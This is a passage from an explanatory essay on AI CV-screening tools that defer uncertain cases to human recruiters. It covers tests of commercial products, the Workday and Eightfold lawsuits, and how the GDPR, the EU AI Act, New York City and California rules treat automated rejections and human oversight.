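Such variation could be a useful trigger for deferral. Two of the ten applications for the legal job scored below the threshold. If each run has a one-in-five chance of scoring below it, a rule that defers a CV when its scores fall on both sides of the threshold would defer this one 48% of the time with three runs and 67% of the time with five. Repeated scoring wouldn't catch errors that the program makes consistently. Both products scored CVs written by ChatGPT above those written by people, even when a ChatGPT CV had a placeholder where the degree should be.

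Talenteria also offered "knockout questions", which disqualify candidates whose answers are unsatisfactory. The testers asked about programming languages and gave Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript as the expected answer. A candidate who listed three of these, along with Rust and SQL, got one star out of four and the label "No match". Talenteria replied that knockout questions are meant for strict requirements, such as a licence or permission to work. It also said it has since updated its models and now lets recruiters override the match score. Manatal did not respond.

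### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). He takes the speed as a sign that Workday's software was making the decisions. Workday says its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that employers do (The Spokesman-Review, 2026, *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*).

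A rejection within minutes is good evidence that no one read the application carefully, but not that an AI score caused the rejection. An employer's own rule, such as rejecting everyone without a work permit, would reject people just as fast. Sellers also cites court filings, according to which about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's software, but that figure doesn't show how many of them a person had read.

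Judge Rita Lin dismissed the original complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. In July she allowed him to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent, according to the law firm Proskauer. She found it plausible that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview. According to the law firm Duane Morris, she reasoned that companies could otherwise escape liability for hiring decisions by handing them to someone else. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, whatever the intention.

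In June 2026 she let further claims under California law go ahead, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She also declined to dismiss a claim that the software uses signs such as gaps in employment to flag people who may have a disability. Workday denies this and says its technology looks only at job qualifications. If the claim is true, the software could also affect the radio officer, who wasn't ill but was looking after her father. None of these rulings is a finding that the software discriminated against anyone, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true.

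The parties now dispute whether the candidates can sue as a group. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have done so. The plaintiffs then asked for class status for claims based on age, sex, disability and race (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). They contend that Workday's tools apply the same screening logic for all its customers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

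Workday opposed class status on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the two filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. Workday also says that candidates report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

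The second argument weakens any inference from a single rejection, but it doesn't settle whether the tools had an effect. Two employers can both reject a candidate and still reject people like him at different rates. Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

A deferral system would need to record whether the model or a person made the decision on each candidate. With these records, employers could show which candidates the software had scored and which of those a recruiter had read about. The parties in this lawsuit are still arguing over both facts.

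### Kistler v. Eightfold

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in January 2026. Their lawyers at Outten & Golden and Towards Justice argue in the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that Eightfold's match score is a consumer report, like a credit report. They do not claim that the model is biased. They allege that Eightfold combines what candidates submit with data from elsewhere and ranks the candidates by "likelihood of success". They also allege that employers typically review only the highly ranked candidates and often discard the others before anyone looks at their applications.

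Eightfold denies the allegations. It says its platform uses data that candidates intentionally share or its customers provide, according to Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire*. It had the case moved to a federal court and in April asked the court to dismiss it. Eightfold argued that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency, as MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports. The two sides finished their written arguments on 9 July and the court cancelled the August hearing, according to Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late*. By early October the court had not ruled on the request or made any findings.

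The case could matter more for confident rejections than for uncertain ones. If a match score is a consumer report, an employer that wants to reject someone because of it must first give the person a copy and a chance to respond. The radio officer could then see that the software had recorded her nine years at sea as "no related experience" and correct it. Candidates could point out such errors even when the model is confident and so doesn't defer to a person. This procedure would help only those who read the notice and know how to reply.

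### Rejections that no person reads

Under deferral, the model still rejects candidates automatically when it is confident. In the invented pool of 1,000 candidates, recruiters read 477 files, and the model rejects about 261 other people, 11 of them suitable, without anyone opening their files. The employer can truthfully say that a person reviews every doubtful case, but that review doesn't help these 261 people. A model trained on prejudiced decisions may also be confident because of that prejudice.

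One way to avoid the problem is to automate only the invitations. Recruiters would then read 738 files instead of 477, which at five minutes each would take about 62 hours instead of 40. But when interview places are limited, each automatic invitation still means that another candidate loses a place.

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, comes closest to requiring something like humble AI. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. For human involvement to count, European data-protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. The British regulator also looks at the degree and quality of the review, according to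 Privacy International.

The right belongs to each candidate, so recruiters reading 477 other files makes no difference to the radio officer's case. The decision about her is solely automated if the model confidently rejects her and nobody looks at her application, but not if the model defers and a recruiter decides from her CV.

Having a recruiter click "confirm" on the confident rejections may not be enough either. The EU's Court of Justice decided a similar question about credit in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given lenders the probability that a person would repay. It argued that the lenders made the decisions, much as Workday argues that employers do. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning seems to fit a recruiter who rejects nearly everyone with a low score.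 It fits much less well when the system defers a candidate and withholds the score, because the recruiter then has no score to draw on, so the legal case for deferral is strongest for the candidates who are deferred.

Article 22 has exceptions, including for explicit consent and for decisions necessary for a contract. Under the authorities' guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to sift them automatically, but one with 100 candidates for a post would find it hard to argue that this was necessary. Under either exception, rejected candidates must be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a person intervene. A deferral system could comply if it also offered a review on request.

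### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The EU AI Act treats software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design it so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, reverse its outputs and stop it. Article 26 requires employers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

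Neither article requires a person to read every file, so a deferral system could comply more easily with the AI Act than with the GDPR. But under Article 14, overseers are also expected to notice when the system goes wrong. An overseer who receives only deferred files can't see that the model is confidently rejecting every seafarer, so they would need access to the rejections too. If a recruiter read 50 of the 261 at random, there would be a 91% chance that the sample included at least one of the 11 suitable people. Reading the sample would take just over four hours and would help the employer detect a fault, provided the recruiter could recognise a suitable candidate. The other 211 people would still have a solely automated decision.

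Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, point to several gaps in the Act, which divides oversight duties between developers and the organisations that use their systems but has no provisions on how an organisation should arrange oversight or how long it should last. A recruiter may have the right training and authority but only thirty seconds to review each file.

### New York City and California

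New York City's Local Law 144 applies when an employer uses a tool to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying only on the tool's output, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. A deferral system meets the first description if it automatically rejects candidates when its confidence is high. The law doesn't require human involvement in a decision, so an employer may still use such a system if the employer publishes the results of a yearly independent bias audit and notifies candidates in advance. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

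The audit compares scores or selection rates between groups. In BABL AI's audit of Eightfold's model, 51.4% of men's applications and 50.8% of women's scored above the median, an impact ratio of 0.987. This is reassuring about the middle of the range, but the gap could be wider or narrower among the highest scores, which matters if an employer reads only those.

Deferral could also distort this measure. Suppose a model scores all 100 candidates from group A but only 60 of 100 from group B, and defers the other 40 to a recruiter, who rejects them all. Half of the scored candidates in each group are above the median and get an interview, so the impact ratio among scored candidates is 1. Among all candidates, 50% of group A and 30% of group B get an interview, a ratio of 0.6. To find this, the audit would have to count the final decisions on deferred candidates as well as the scores.

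California has two sets of rules. Its civil-rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to systems that make employment decisions or help people make them. The regulations don't require a person to review each case, and an employer isn't exempt because a recruiter is involved.

The state's privacy regulations do define human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. From January 2027, a larger business that makes a significant decision without this involvement will have to notify the candidate and usually offer an opt-out. It won't have to offer the opt-out if the candidate can appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Nor will it have to for some hiring tools that assess only a candidate's ability to do the job, if it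 has checked that they work and don't discriminate.

These privacy rules would cover candidates that a deferral system rejects automatically because it is confident, but not deferred files that a person properly reviews. The regulations allow automatic rejection but let some candidates have a person review the decision. National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that California's legislature has also advanced a bill called the "No Robo Bosses Act".

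### Should the law require human oversight?

Corrêa and colleagues give three reasons for requiring human oversight. People may catch a system's errors and biases. They can be held responsible, which software can't. They can also respond to circumstances that a fixed standard ignores, as when a teacher gives a failing pupil more time after learning that the pupil has been caring for siblings. A recruiter who learned why the radio officer stopped work for fourteen months could make a similar allowance.

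In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't do what most of them require. He argues that people defer to the algorithm when they shouldn't, override it when it is right, and often can't tell a good output from a bad one. Requiring oversight may then do harm, because it makes a poor system look safe enough to use and shifts the blame to the person overseeing it. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its overseers can do their job. The public would then have a say before the agency went ahead.

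Corrêa and colleagues accept that overseers may rely too much on the system or lack the time and knowledge to challenge it. Oversight still seems preferable to them as an extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view. They note that the Act tries to address some of these problems by requiring investment in AI literacy.

This reply works if the employer would use the system anyway, because even a weak check may then catch something. It is less persuasive if the employer feels able to use the system only because of the check, the situation that worries Green. It also assumes that the check does no harm. The recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's study followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one, so they would have been a poor safeguard.

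The argument from responsibility is harder to dismiss, because a reviewer can answer for a decision without being more accurate than the model. But a recruiter can reasonably answer only for files she has read, so responsibility for the 261 confident rejections has to lie with whoever chose the model and set its thresholds. The ruling that Workday could be liable as an agent lends this view some support, although it concerns the vendor and not the employer's managers.

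Green's objection is especially strong for systems that defer, because "a person reviews every uncertain case" sounds like a strong safeguard but may be true even when the model confidently rejects suitable candidates. His remedy is also easier to apply to these systems, because the employer has already specified which decisions people make and which the model makes. A regulator could ask for evidence on each. For the deferred files, the employer would have to show that its recruiters do better than the model. For the rejections, it would have to interview some of the rejected candidates, chosen at random, to find out how many were suitable. Private employers don't need the public's approval to buy software, so a regulator would have to make this evidence a condition of using it.
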